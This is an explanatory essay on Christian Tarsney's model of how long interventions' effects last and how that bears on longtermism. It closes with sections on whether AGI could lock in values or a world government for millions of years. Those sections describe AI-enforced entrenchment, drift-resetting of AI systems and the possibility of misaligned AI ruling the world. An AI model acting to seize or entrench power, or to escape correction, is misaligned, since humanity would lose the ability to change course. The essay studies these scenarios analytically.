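# Tarsney's Model of Lasting Interventions and the Dispute over How Long AI Lock-in Would Last

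## The question behind the model: can we make a difference that lasts?

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on possible effects on the far future, in most choices or at least in most of the important ones. Its defenders include the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Their argument starts from how large the future could be. Civilization could last some 500 million years on Earth before a brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. If people settle other star systems, they could also use far more matter and energy than Earth has.

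The argument relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so someone who ranks options this way prefers it to saving 900 people for certain. When the future is big enough, even tiny probabilities matter a great deal. Christian Tarsney (2019) opened a talk called *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* with a famous calculation of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had put the potential of the future at 10^54 years of life for digital minds. Bostrom reckoned that even if this figure had only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or equally lasting ruin) by 10^-18 of a percentage point would be worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives.

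Tarsney, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, doubted that this was enough. Effects further in the future are harder to foresee, so the probabilities shrink as the stakes grow. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, published in the journal Synthese in 2023, Tarsney asks whether the probabilities shrink faster than the stakes grow.

### Grounds for doubt

The plainest evidence comes from forecasting records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on politics and economics often predicted little better than chance, and the few studies that compare short and long horizons find that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. One study of technology forecasts even concluded that the long-term ones did worse than random guesses. But Tarsney notes that in Tetlock's data, accuracy falls toward chance about five years out but stays significantly above it, and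 that "long-term" in this literature means ten years or more. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. The studies therefore show a decline over years and decades, and extending that trend to a million years requires guessing its shape.

There is also a theoretical reason for pessimism. Some complex systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting conditions grow into very large ones. If societies are chaotic in the respects that matter, nobody could measure the present precisely enough to predict an action's distant effects. In the 2019 talk, however, Tarsney granted that human civilization may not be chaotic in the relevant sense.

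History also offers hardly any examples of people who foresaw the effects of their actions even centuries ahead, though the founders of family fortunes and dynasties may be an exception. In a second talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney (2019) suggested that one likely cause is ideas that nobody has had yet. A forecaster in 1800 had neither the theory of evolution nor the concept of computing, and forecasters today may lack ideas just as basic. By 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore similarly held that no rational person would base a choice on forecasts reaching beyond a few centuries.

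To test whether this worry alone is enough to defeat longtermism, Tarsney grants longtermists the moral theory that suits them best. He assumes that rational people assign a precise probability to every possibility that bears on their choice, that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, and that people should choose the option with the highest expected value. He calls this combination "expectational utilitarianism." The probabilities are those that a person's evidence supports given their actual reasoning abilities, not those that an ideal reasoner would reach.

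On matters of fact, by contrast, he picks estimates that count against longtermism. He assumes, for example, that the danger of catastrophe in the far future never declines, though many people expect it to fall once humans live around several stars. A result that favors longtermism despite these estimates should impress anyone who accepts his moral assumptions. It will be much less convincing to a reader who denies that a larger happy population makes the world better, or who thinks that no evidence could support an exact probability about the year one million.

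### Persistent differences

Tarsney considers only what he calls persistent-difference strategies. Someone using such a strategy chooses a state of the world, S, that they expect to be better than its absence, not-S. They act to bring about S where not-S would have occurred, and hope the world will then remain in S through a long period in which it would otherwise have remained in not-S. S could be the existence of legal rights or democratic institutions, or the survival of civilization. Tarsney sets aside plans to speed up economic growth, which fit this pattern badly because they bring forward growth that would have happened anyway.

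One of Tarsney's own examples is a campaign for an independent judiciary in some country. The campaign's value for the far future depends on four factors. *Importance* is how much better it is, at any given time, for the country to have independent courts than to lack them. *Tractability* is how much the campaign can raise the probability that the country has them at some future date. *Persistence* is how unlikely the country is, in any year, to lose such courts once it has them. *Complement persistence* is how unlikely the country is, in any year, to acquire them if it lacks them. This last factor is easy to forget. If the country would have reformed its courts thirty years later anyway, the campaign gave it only thirty years of better justice, even if the courts then last a thousand years.

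Tarsney uses the term "persistence skepticism" for the view that longtermists go wrong mainly about the last two factors. He thinks it is the most plausible form of doubt for anyone who accepts his moral assumptions, partly for an arithmetical reason. Naive estimates of what longtermist projects achieve exceed any near-term good by many orders of magnitude, so an objection has to reduce them by many orders of magnitude to matter. A yearly chance of losing the effect can do that because it compounds. If the chance is one in a thousand per year, an effect has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Tarsney thinks plausible pessimism about importance or tractability could hardly reduce the estimates that much.

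He also points out that many doubts about doing good apply to near-term projects as well. Existing arrangements may be so stable that altruists rarely change them, or people may get used to improvements and end up no happier. Either would lower the value of both health aid this year and projects for the far future, without changing how the two compare. Doubts about whether effects last, however, weaken the case for far-future projects in particular.

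This second argument works only against general doubts. A skeptic could still hold that health aid does a great deal of good but that a grant to prevent extinction does practically none. Tarsney allows that someone could argue for a much smaller effect than he assumes, by claiming that the world is too chaotic to steer even over decades, or that its course is already too fixed to change. Tractability can therefore still be challenged, though he expects that challenge to be less fruitful.

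Persistence skeptics can accept that some effects last. A person who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not have been there otherwise. But nobody has any reason to care whether it is there. In the second 2019 talk, Tarsney suggested that such effects may last because they do not matter. Initials carved deep into a rock in an empty field may survive for ages because no one has a reason to remove them, whereas a constitution matters to many people, and some of them will want to change it. If he is right, the changes most worth making will tend to be among the hardest to sustain. He offered this as a hunch that nobody had yet studied rigorously.

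### Too little power, or too little knowledge?

People might fail to make a lasting difference for two reasons. The first, which Tarsney calls the control challenge, is that they may lack the power to make lasting improvements, because whatever they change soon reverts or would soon have come about without them. The second, the epistemic challenge, is that some available actions would improve the far future, but nobody can tell which ones. For instance, certain institutions or values may settle into one of several stable arrangements and then rarely leave it, which is the idea behind fears of AI lock-in. People could influence these institutions and values while they were still malleable, but only if they knew which ones they were.

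Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge far more plausible, and argues for this with a thought experiment about a person of ordinary strength and means who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action open to them. This person could write a book of exact instructions for the world's key individuals and institutions, and include enough new theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that come true for the right people to trust it. It is hard to believe that such a person could find no way to improve the far future.

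That seems right, but it proves less than it appears to, because knowledge on this scale would get a person past almost any obstacle. By this test, nearly every lack of power would count as a lack of knowledge. The distinction matters little anyway. Tarsney's model contains a single set of probabilities, which he reads as the ones our evidence supports, and an effect that will probably fade has a low expected value whichever challenge explains the fading.

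### Nullifying events

To put numbers on persistence, Tarsney imagines a philanthropic organization with $1 million to grant. It can spend the money on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, for example by funding research on pandemics from novel pathogens. Here S is "the accessible universe contains an intelligent civilization". The accessible universe is everything a traveler from Earth could reach at or below the speed of light. Tarsney chose this example mainly because its quantities are easier to estimate than those of a campaign for better values or institutions.

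Tarsney takes the far future to begin 1,000 years from now. Beyond that point, people may foresee broad trends but not particular events. The research grant acts only before this boundary, by making it slightly likelier that humanity survives until then. After the boundary, the world sooner or later undergoes what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative event, such as a self-destructive war, a lethal pathogen, or a cosmic disaster, puts the world in not-S. A positive event puts the world in S, as when a new intelligent species evolves on Earth after humans have died out, or an expanding civilization arrives from elsewhere.

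Suppose that humanity survives the first 1,000 years with the grant and dies out without it. The dates below come from the June 2019 talk, where Tarsney imagined a war 100 years after the boundary and, in a separate case, a new species appearing about a million years after humanity dies out.

| | At the boundary (year 1,000) | Just before the event | Just after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in year 1,100, with the grant | S | S | not-S |
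| War in year 1,100, without the grant | not-S | not-S | not-S |
| New species after a million years, with the grant | S | S | S |
| New species after a million years, without the grant | not-S | not-S | S |

In the first case, the grant adds a century of civilization beyond the boundary. Without the grant, nobody is left to fight the war, but from year 1,100 on the universe is empty either way. In the second case, the grant adds about a million years. The new species is good by Tarsney's own standard, yet it ends the grant's effect as surely as the war does, because civilization now exists whether or not humanity survived. Once the two histories have reached the same state, whatever happens next can be expected to happen in both, so later events cannot bring the effect back.

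The rarer negative events are, the more persistent S is, and the same holds for positive events and the complement of S. Either kind of event ends the effect, so Tarsney uses *r* for the expected number of both kinds combined per year.

Tarsney calls nullifying events "exogenous", meaning only that they are probabilistically independent of the choice between the two grants, as far as the person choosing can tell. They can come from outside a civilization, like an asteroid, or from within it, like a self-destructive war. The model assumes, for example, that funding pandemic research today makes a war in year 1,100 neither more nor less likely, given that civilization survives until then. This is a substantial assumption, because pandemic research might leave behind knowledge or institutions that also protect people after the boundary, and the model would leave out that benefit.

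### From working paper to article

Most of this was in place by June 2019, and in October Tarsney told an audience that the paper was online. The vocabulary was still changing. Tarsney (2020), the third version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, called the central worry "Weak Attractors", used "short-termist" rather than "neartermist" for projects, and discussed the difference between power and knowledge in a footnote. Persistent-difference strategies and the four factors appear in the fourth version, Tarsney (2022), which also moves the control challenge into the main text. The Global Priorities Institute lists the revised paper as Working Paper No. 3-2022.

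The 2023 article also changes the rival use of the $1 million. In 2019 and 2020, it was cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, worth 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). The new rival is public health programs, modeled on vitamin A supplements, which Tarsney values at 10,000. The existential-risk grant therefore wins only if the rate of nullifying events is below 0.000135 a year, down from 0.000182. The stronger rival accounts for the whole drop, since Tarsney's estimates of the value that Earth and each settled star would produce are the same in life years in the 2020 and 2023 versions. He also corrected a tenfold error in the density of stars beyond the Milky Way, but this barely affects the threshold.

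## The equations, and how rare nullifying events must be

The threshold of 0.000135 nullifying events a year comes from what Tarsney calls the cubic growth model. He assumes that if humanity survives the next 1,000 years, it will settle other star systems, spreading in all directions at a constant speed. The number of stars within reach then grows roughly with the cube of time, and so does the welfare at stake. Against this growth he sets the chance, which rises every year, that a nullifying event has already ended the grant's effect:

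EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s · n((t − t_l)s)] · e^(−rt) dt, for t from 0 to t_f

L is the existential-risk grant, and t is the number of years since the start of the far future. The expression in square brackets is the yearly value of having a civilization rather than none, on Earth and around every star settled so far. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has occurred by year t. The integral sums the product of these two over time, and the total is multiplied by p, the grant's effect on the chance of reaching the far future. Tarsney measures value in valons (V). One valon is 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, the yield of the alternative public health grant, so the existential-risk grant has the higher expected value if EV(L) is above 1 V.

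| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the probability that civilization exists at the boundary | 2×10⁻¹⁴ |
| v_e | Value per year on Earth | 6×10⁵ V |
| v_s | Value per year around each settled star | 3×10⁴ V |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2×10⁻⁵ per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, 2.9×10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| s | Speed of settlement | 0.1 of light speed |
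| t_l | Start of settlement | 0 (1,000 years from now) |
| t_f | End of the period counted | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |
| r | Nullifying events per year | left open |

Tarsney derives *p* from a deliberately pessimistic guess. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next 1,000 years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that period. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is 2×10⁻¹² of the total. That fraction of one percentage point is 2×10⁻¹⁴, or one chance in 50 trillion. Tarsney also calculates higher values from other estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's figures for biosecurity spending imply a *p* of at least 6.4×10⁻¹⁴ and perhaps 8×10⁻¹⁰, and an estimate by Benjamin Todd implies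 10⁻⁷.

Tarsney assumes that civilization on Earth will keep producing about 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually, as it does today. In his Space Opera scenario, an average star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives now, though he admits that the number is fairly arbitrary. In his alternative scenario, Dyson Spheres, settlers surround each star with computers that run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds, and he puts the yearly value per star at 10²⁰ V. The main calculation uses the Space Opera figure.

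The assumed speed is less cautious than the other values. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, settlement would be so slow that the results would hardly differ from those for a humanity that stays home, unless nullifying events were very rare. The constant rate *r* is also a simplification, but it applies only after year 1,000. As Elliott Thornley notes in a *Summary* of the paper, it is therefore compatible with the view that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that will end within a few centuries.

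If people never settle other stars, the settlement term disappears. Tarsney calls what remains the steady state model:

EV(L) = p · v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, for t from 0 to t_f

Here he lowers t_f to the 500 million years for which Earth may stay habitable.

### Working out the thresholds

The Earth-bound case is simpler. Over a long enough period, the integral of e^(−rt) is about 1/r, which is also the average wait for the first nullifying event. Multiplying *p* by v_e gives 1.2×10⁻⁸ V per year, so the grant is worth about 1.2×10⁻⁸/r V. That exceeds 1 V only if *r* is below about 1.2×10⁻⁸ per year, which means an average wait of more than about 83 million years. The 500-million-year limit barely affects this threshold, but it caps the grant's value at 6 V even if nullifying events never happen.

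With settlement, the frontier is 0.1t light years away after t years. A sphere of that radius contains (4/3)π(0.1t)³ × 2.2×10⁻⁵ stars, or about 9.2×10⁻⁸ t³. At 3×10⁴ V each, they produce about 0.002765 t³ V per year. This overtakes Earth's output after some 600 years, when settlers have reached 20 stars, so Earth's share hardly matters over longer periods. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, which gives

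EV(L) ≈ 2×10⁻¹⁴ × 0.002765 × 6/r⁴ ≈ 3.32×10⁻¹⁶/r⁴

Setting this equal to 1 V and taking the fourth root gives an *r* of about 1.35×10⁻⁴, or an average wait of 7,400 years. With settlement, the grant is therefore the better option even if nullifying events are about 11,000 times as frequent as the Earth-bound threshold allows.

The fourth power makes the result very sensitive to *r*: halving the rate multiplies the grant's value by sixteen. This holds until settlers pass the edge of the Milky Way, 1.3 million years after they start, and find stars about 76,000 times as sparse. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ the short formula already gives seven times too much. These are some of Tarsney's results from the full equations:

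| r (events per year) | Average wait | Value with settlement | Time by which 99% of that value has arrived | Value if Earth-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.00000123 V | 542 years | 0.0000012 V |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.000344 V | 10,000 years | 0.000012 V |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.32 V | 100,000 years | 0.00012 V |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,200 V | 1 million years | 0.0012 V |
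| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47.4 million V | 5.6 million years | 0.012 V |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 449 billion V | 1 billion years | 1.19 V |

Much of the value comes from unusually long survival. At the settlement threshold, the yearly contribution to that value peaks about 22,000 years after the boundary, when there is only a 5 percent chance that no nullifying event has occurred.

Tarsney is fairly confident that *r* is below 0.01 and sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰, so it could be on either side of 0.000135. The most pessimistic academic estimate of present danger he knows of comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, or a risk of about 0.0069 a year. Most other estimates imply at least 0.0001. If a spacefaring civilization were as safe as the optimists think humanity is now, the two grants would be close in value. If it were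 in as much danger as Rees thought humanity was, the existential-risk grant would be worth about two-millionths as much as the other grant.

With the low values Tarsney chose for *p* and v_e, the Earth-bound threshold looks far harder to meet. He thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed it by itself. But the threshold rises in direct proportion to both values. Suppose that $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk (p = 10⁻¹⁰) and that Earth someday supports a hundred times as much welfare as today (v_e = 6×10⁷). The grant then wins if *r* is below about 0.006, meaning that nullifying events come less than once every 170 years or so on average. Tarsney considers that entirely realistic, though Rees's rate would be slightly too high. The verdict for an Earth-bound humanity thus depends at least as much on *p* as on *r*, whereas with settlement,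 even a thousandfold error in *p* moves the threshold by less than a factor of six.

### When nobody knows the rate

Each calculation so far has used a single value of *r*. Tarsney argues that this is the wrong way to decide, because nobody knows the rate and an expected value has to average over the possible rates. That average can be enormous even if the most likely rate makes the grant nearly worthless.

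Tarsney asks what minimum probability a person could reasonably give to a few favorable hypotheses, rather than inventing a full probability distribution. He proposes at least one in a thousand for eventual settlement and, given settlement, at least one in a thousand for a rate of 10⁻⁶ or lower, which together make at least one in a million. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ the grant is worth 47.4 million V, so a one-in-a-million probability contributes about 47 V, enough to put the grant well ahead. The grant would still come out ahead if the combined probability were one in 40 million.

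Uncertainty about the rate also makes the expected risk fall over time if no nullifying event occurs. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that the rate is one in 1,000 a year, and gives the remaining 0.1 percent to one in a million. If the higher rate were correct, there would be only a 0.0045 percent chance of 10,000 years passing without a nullifying event. If that many years do pass without one, the probability of the lower rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 96 percent, and the expected yearly risk falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 22,000. The further ahead one looks, the more the answer depends on the lowest rate one takes seriously. Anyone who wants to reject the grant because effects fade must therefore be almost certain that they fade, rather than just think it probable.

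Tarsney also assumes at least a one-in-a-million chance of the Dyson Spheres scenario, given settlement. Combined with the low rate, this raises the grant's minimum value to about 160 billion V. An anonymous reviewer thought the probability of Dyson spheres might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney replied that this was overconfident but conceded that such judgments are partly subjective. The value of 47 V does not depend on that dispute, because it is based on the Space Opera figure.

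In a 2022 critique written for a contest in finding flaws in influential arguments, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that this method is biased upward. The value of a settled star, unlike a speed or a rate of events, can be negative, because settlers might bring factory farming or run simulated minds that suffer. Tarsney gives weight to an enormously good outcome and assumes, in a footnote, that everything short of it averages zero or better. A star full of suffering minds could be as bad as a Dyson sphere is good. On Tarsney's figures, such an outcome would need only about 3×10⁻¹⁶ times the probability of the Space Opera to cancel that scenario's value.

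Without the footnote's assumption, Tarsney's minimum values are not minimums, as the objection says, but this need not reverse the result. If enormously bad outcomes were 90 percent as likely as equally large good ones, the 160 billion V would shrink to about 16 billion V. The bad outcomes would have to be at least as likely as the good ones to eliminate the advantage. Friedman and colleagues think the good outcomes probably do outweigh the bad, and concede that the bias does not change the paper's result. That concession rests on a judgment about what settlers would do, which cannot be derived from any value of *r*.

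### The price: relying on tiny probabilities

Under this defense of longtermism, people should act on remote chances of vast payoffs. Philosophers call an unlimited willingness to do so "fanaticism" and often illustrate it with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an enormous reward for the contents of your wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is honest makes paying the better bet.

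To measure how far a choice depends on such chances, Tarsney suggests ordering each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, deleting the worst and the best up to some probability μ at each end, and recalculating the expected values. The smallest μ that changes which option has the highest expected value is μ*. He scores the choice as 1 − 2μ*, so a score near 1 means that the decision depends on extreme and improbable outcomes. On his cautious estimates, μ* could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. For someone who accepts a *p* of 10⁻⁷ and thinks each of the favorable assumptions about the far future more likely than not, it could be 10⁻⁸ or more.

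Both figures give a score very close to 1, so the measure does little to distinguish a cautious longtermist from a reckless one. Tarsney acknowledges that it also gives a high score to any choice between two nearly tied options. The chance of making a difference is small partly because the calculation considers a single grant. Tarsney estimates that all of humanity working together could shift the odds of survival by one percentage point, which is not negligible. However, pooling effort does not make settlement or a very low rate of nullifying events more likely.

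Philosophers still dispute whether it is irrational to ignore small probabilities. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that people who reject fanaticism end up with worse problems. For example, their ranking of two options may have to depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney takes a middle position in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). He requires people to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Because people are deeply unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains, a long shot with a high expected value can meet this test against a safe option, provided its probability is not too small. Tarsney's rough estimate of the cutoff is one in a billion or lower. A *p* of 10⁻⁷ is well above this cutoff, but 2×10⁻¹⁴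 is high enough only if the background uncertainty is far greater than his minimum.

Tarsney is inclined to think that even an opponent of fanaticism must favor the existential-risk grant when it has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline. He concludes that the epistemic challenge is serious and probably affects how a utilitarian should spend money, but is not fatal to longtermism. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

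Friedman and colleagues complain that he stops at a convenient point. Someone who maximized expected value would give in to the mugger, and such wagers would outweigh any calculation about stars. They also suggest avoiding the problem by counting only the people alive today. Seven billion people with 40 years left each would lose 280 billion years of life in an extinction (the critique mistakenly gives 28 billion). A *p* of 10⁻⁷ would then be worth 28,000 years of life, nearly three times the yield of the public health grant. If Todd's estimate is right, the case for the extinction-risk grant doesn't depend on the far future or a low *r*, though it depends on both if *p* is 2×10⁻¹⁴.

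### The first thousand years

Nullifying events enter Tarsney's equations only after year 1,000. Friedman and colleagues imagine a dialogue in which a skeptic named Sandy discovers that the grant's effect must last a thousand years before anyone asks how long it will last. They doubt that anyone highly skeptical of persistence would accept this assumption.

Tarsney defines *p* as the grant's effect on the probability that civilization exists at the boundary, so anything that undoes the effect earlier lowers *p*. Preventing an extinction this decade matters at the boundary only if humanity also survives everything else until then. At Rees's even odds per century, humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries is about one in 1,000, so *p* would be a thousandth of the reduction in risk this decade.

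If Tarsney's 2×10⁻¹⁴ left this out and *p* had to be divided by 1,000, the threshold with settlement would fall from 1.35×10⁻⁴ to about 2.4×10⁻⁵. The average wait for a nullifying event would then have to be at least 42,000 years instead of 7,400, which is stricter but still within the range Tarsney considers plausible. The argument from uncertainty would be weakened more, because the 47 V would shrink to 0.047 V. Restoring the grant's lead without Dyson spheres would require giving settlement with a rate of 10⁻⁶ a probability of about one in 47,000 rather than one in a million. If humanity stays on Earth, the grant is worth at most 6 V even before *p* is reduced, so dividing *p* by more than six would make the grant lose at every value of *r*.

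The definition of *p* therefore allows for early fade-out, but Tarsney's derivation of his number does not show that he has allowed enough for it. He spreads one percentage point evenly over a thousand years of work, so a grant made today gets the same credit as work done in year 990, when people would need to see only ten years ahead. Sandy makes a similar complaint. Tarsney argues that early money should do more than later money, since it can also prevent early catastrophes, and that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the average dollar. MichaelA's 2021 forum post, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, accepted the point about neglect but questioned the one about timing, because later donors may know more and have opportunities that do not exist yet.

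A commenter on the same post, MichaelStJules, raised a different worry, that the grant might do harm. Pandemic research could release a pathogen, for instance. If the chance of causing extinction exceeded the chance of preventing it by even one in 50 trillion, *p* would be as negative as Tarsney's estimate is positive. When the estimated benefit is this small, it is hard to establish whether the true value is above or below zero. Friedman and colleagues say that adjusting *p* to account for early fade-out adds complexity that is hard to justify. It seems fairer to say that the adjustment is legitimate but makes much of the skeptic's case depend on *p*, for which nobody has good evidence.

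The equations also describe effects that wear off gradually instead of being ended by a single event. A program might teach one generation of leaders to defuse crises, but their successors might forget the lessons. If the training prevents a nuclear war in year ten, humanity's survival does not depend on later leaders remembering it. Forgetting limits how many wars the program can prevent, so it belongs in *p*. But if the aim were to give leaders better values, forgetting would undo the achievement itself. At a loss of 1 percent a year, only about one part in 22,000 would remain at the boundary. Beyond it, steady fading would reduce the program's value exactly as if *r* were higher by 1 percent a year.

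## Would a state locked in by AI last?

Tarsney worked out his thresholds for a grant to reduce extinction risk, but he meant the model to cover attempts to improve institutions or values as well. He expects such reforms to do worse. Near the end of the Synthese article, he says *r* is probably higher for reforms than for human survival, because people can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it later if today's reformers fail. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could lock in a society's values or institutions for ages has to hold that at least some reforms are exceptions.

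In April 2021 MichaelA wrote that the remark had made preventing the lock-in of a bad government or bad values seem a somewhat lower priority. Another forum user, jackmalde, asked whether lock-in doesn't imply persistence by definition. MichaelA answered that a state that looked locked in might not really be. jackmalde, who had mostly watched the talk and skimmed the paper, replied that Tarsney treats the point as more or less obvious and hardly argues for it. That criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the 2023 article, where the claim still rests on intuition.

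jackmalde also quoted a contrary argument by Greaves and MacAskill. They describe "non-extinction attractor states", conditions other than extinction that the world would be unlikely to leave once it had entered them. One of their examples is a strong world government. Governments have often fallen to foreign rivals, and a world government would have none. Others have fallen to revolutions and coups, but surveillance could prevent the first, and police and armies run by AI could rule out the second.

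### How AI could hold a state in place

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are roughly those an observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours. Toby Ord had defined lock-in as key features of civilization becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires deciding whose options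 count, which is hard when the beings in charge were built not to want certain changes. They worry most about "global value lock-in", after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

The first step of the argument is that an institution with AGI could store whole minds instead of relying on writing. Writing preserves too little for anyone to work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology. The stored minds might be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time learning how the founders wanted their rules applied in difficult cases.

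Digital copies can also avoid gradual decay. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping before the next check. A majority vote among three copies then gives the wrong answer about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001 percent. Computers can protect calculations the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. This works only if the errors are independent, and a meteor would destroy every copy in the same building, so the institution would keep copies all over the Earth and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase its goals.

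Storing a goal is useless unless the AI systems that run the institution pursue it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to ensure this, and in late 2026 developers still had no reliable way to set a model's goals. Finnveden and colleagues expect the problem to be solved given enough time, partly because lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban any competing AI. If the problem proves too hard, they think misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics would not continue then either.

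Even a system that starts with the right goals has to learn about a changing world, and this learning might alter its goals. The institution could guard against this by restarting the original version and having it evaluate its successors' actions. It could also brief many copies of the original in different ways and check whether they reach the same conclusions. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned a great deal, and the institution could often reset the latter to a state it had already tested.

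The last step is defense, for which Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, whose loyal AI systems far outnumber everyone else. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

### What "millions of years" means for *r*

A state that lasts a million years on average has an *r* of 10⁻⁶, but a high probability of lasting that long requires a lower rate:

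| Duration | *r* if this is the average wait | *r* for a 90 percent chance of lasting this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 billion years | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 trillion years | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹³ |

All of these rates are far below 0.000135, the threshold for Tarsney's extinction grant if people settle other stars. However, Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Such a civilization would not settle the stars, so the Earth-bound threshold of 1.2×10⁻⁸ would apply, and a rate of 10⁻⁷ is too high to meet it. With Tarsney's cautious figures, persistence therefore adds the least value in the kind of lock-in that is easiest to sustain. A project aimed at values would have its own *p* and its own yearly value, so neither threshold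 applies to it exactly.

They are less sure about longer periods. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they would give at least a 20 percent chance that this is feasible. They consider the arguments about storage and defense solid, but they are less certain about giving AI systems the right goals and preventing drift, because they cannot show that they have identified every way goals might change.

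### Immortal rulers and designed successors

William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, answers the washout objection that the effects of present actions fade or cancel out over long periods. MacAskill relies on *AGI and Lock-in* to argue that AI could enforce a constitution forever, and adds several ways values could last longer than they usually do.

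One is immortality. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might someday choose their children's. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, a generation that designed the next generation could entrench its own moral mistakes. People might also edit themselves. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to future evidence.

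These mechanisms need not all exist at the start. A world government that could expect to stay in power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a government locked in by AI has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each stage of its rule, and the first stage lasts a decade and each later one twice as long as the one before. It would have about a 48 percent chance of surviving seven stages, which would take it past Tarsney's boundary at 1,000 years, and about a 17 percent chance of surviving seventeen, which would take it past a million years. A government with a 10 percent risk every decade would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. Even with doubling stages, the risk adds up, leaving a 2 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. For the government's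 rule to be permanent, the risk per stage would have to fall as well.

Tarsney's constant *r* leaves this pattern out, though he lists rates that change over time among the improvements he would like to see.

MacAskill thinks events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, leaving about two-thirds to be settled later. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These estimates are his own judgment rather than the output of a model.

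### The evidence of history

So far, almost nothing has stayed fixed for long. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad argues that for most actions the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as the size of the effect grows, so these effects add little to expected value. He calls this drop in probability "rapid diminution" and supports it with economists' research on how long the effects of historical events last. Researchers found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

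Researchers have found some apparent exceptions. The plow may have shaped the division of labor between men and women, and the slave trade may have reduced trust in the African regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that other scholars dispute many of these findings, that such cases are rare, and that most of them also had short-term effects of comparable importance. He makes an exception for survival, since "not being extinct" can last a very long time. This is close to Tarsney's view that extinction is unusually hard to undo.

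MacAskill accepts that history has constantly changed but denies that it must keep changing, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Finnveden and colleagues go through the reasons governments have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. New technologies have changed values too, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. A world government run by ageless AI systems would face none of these pressures once there were no major inventions left to make.

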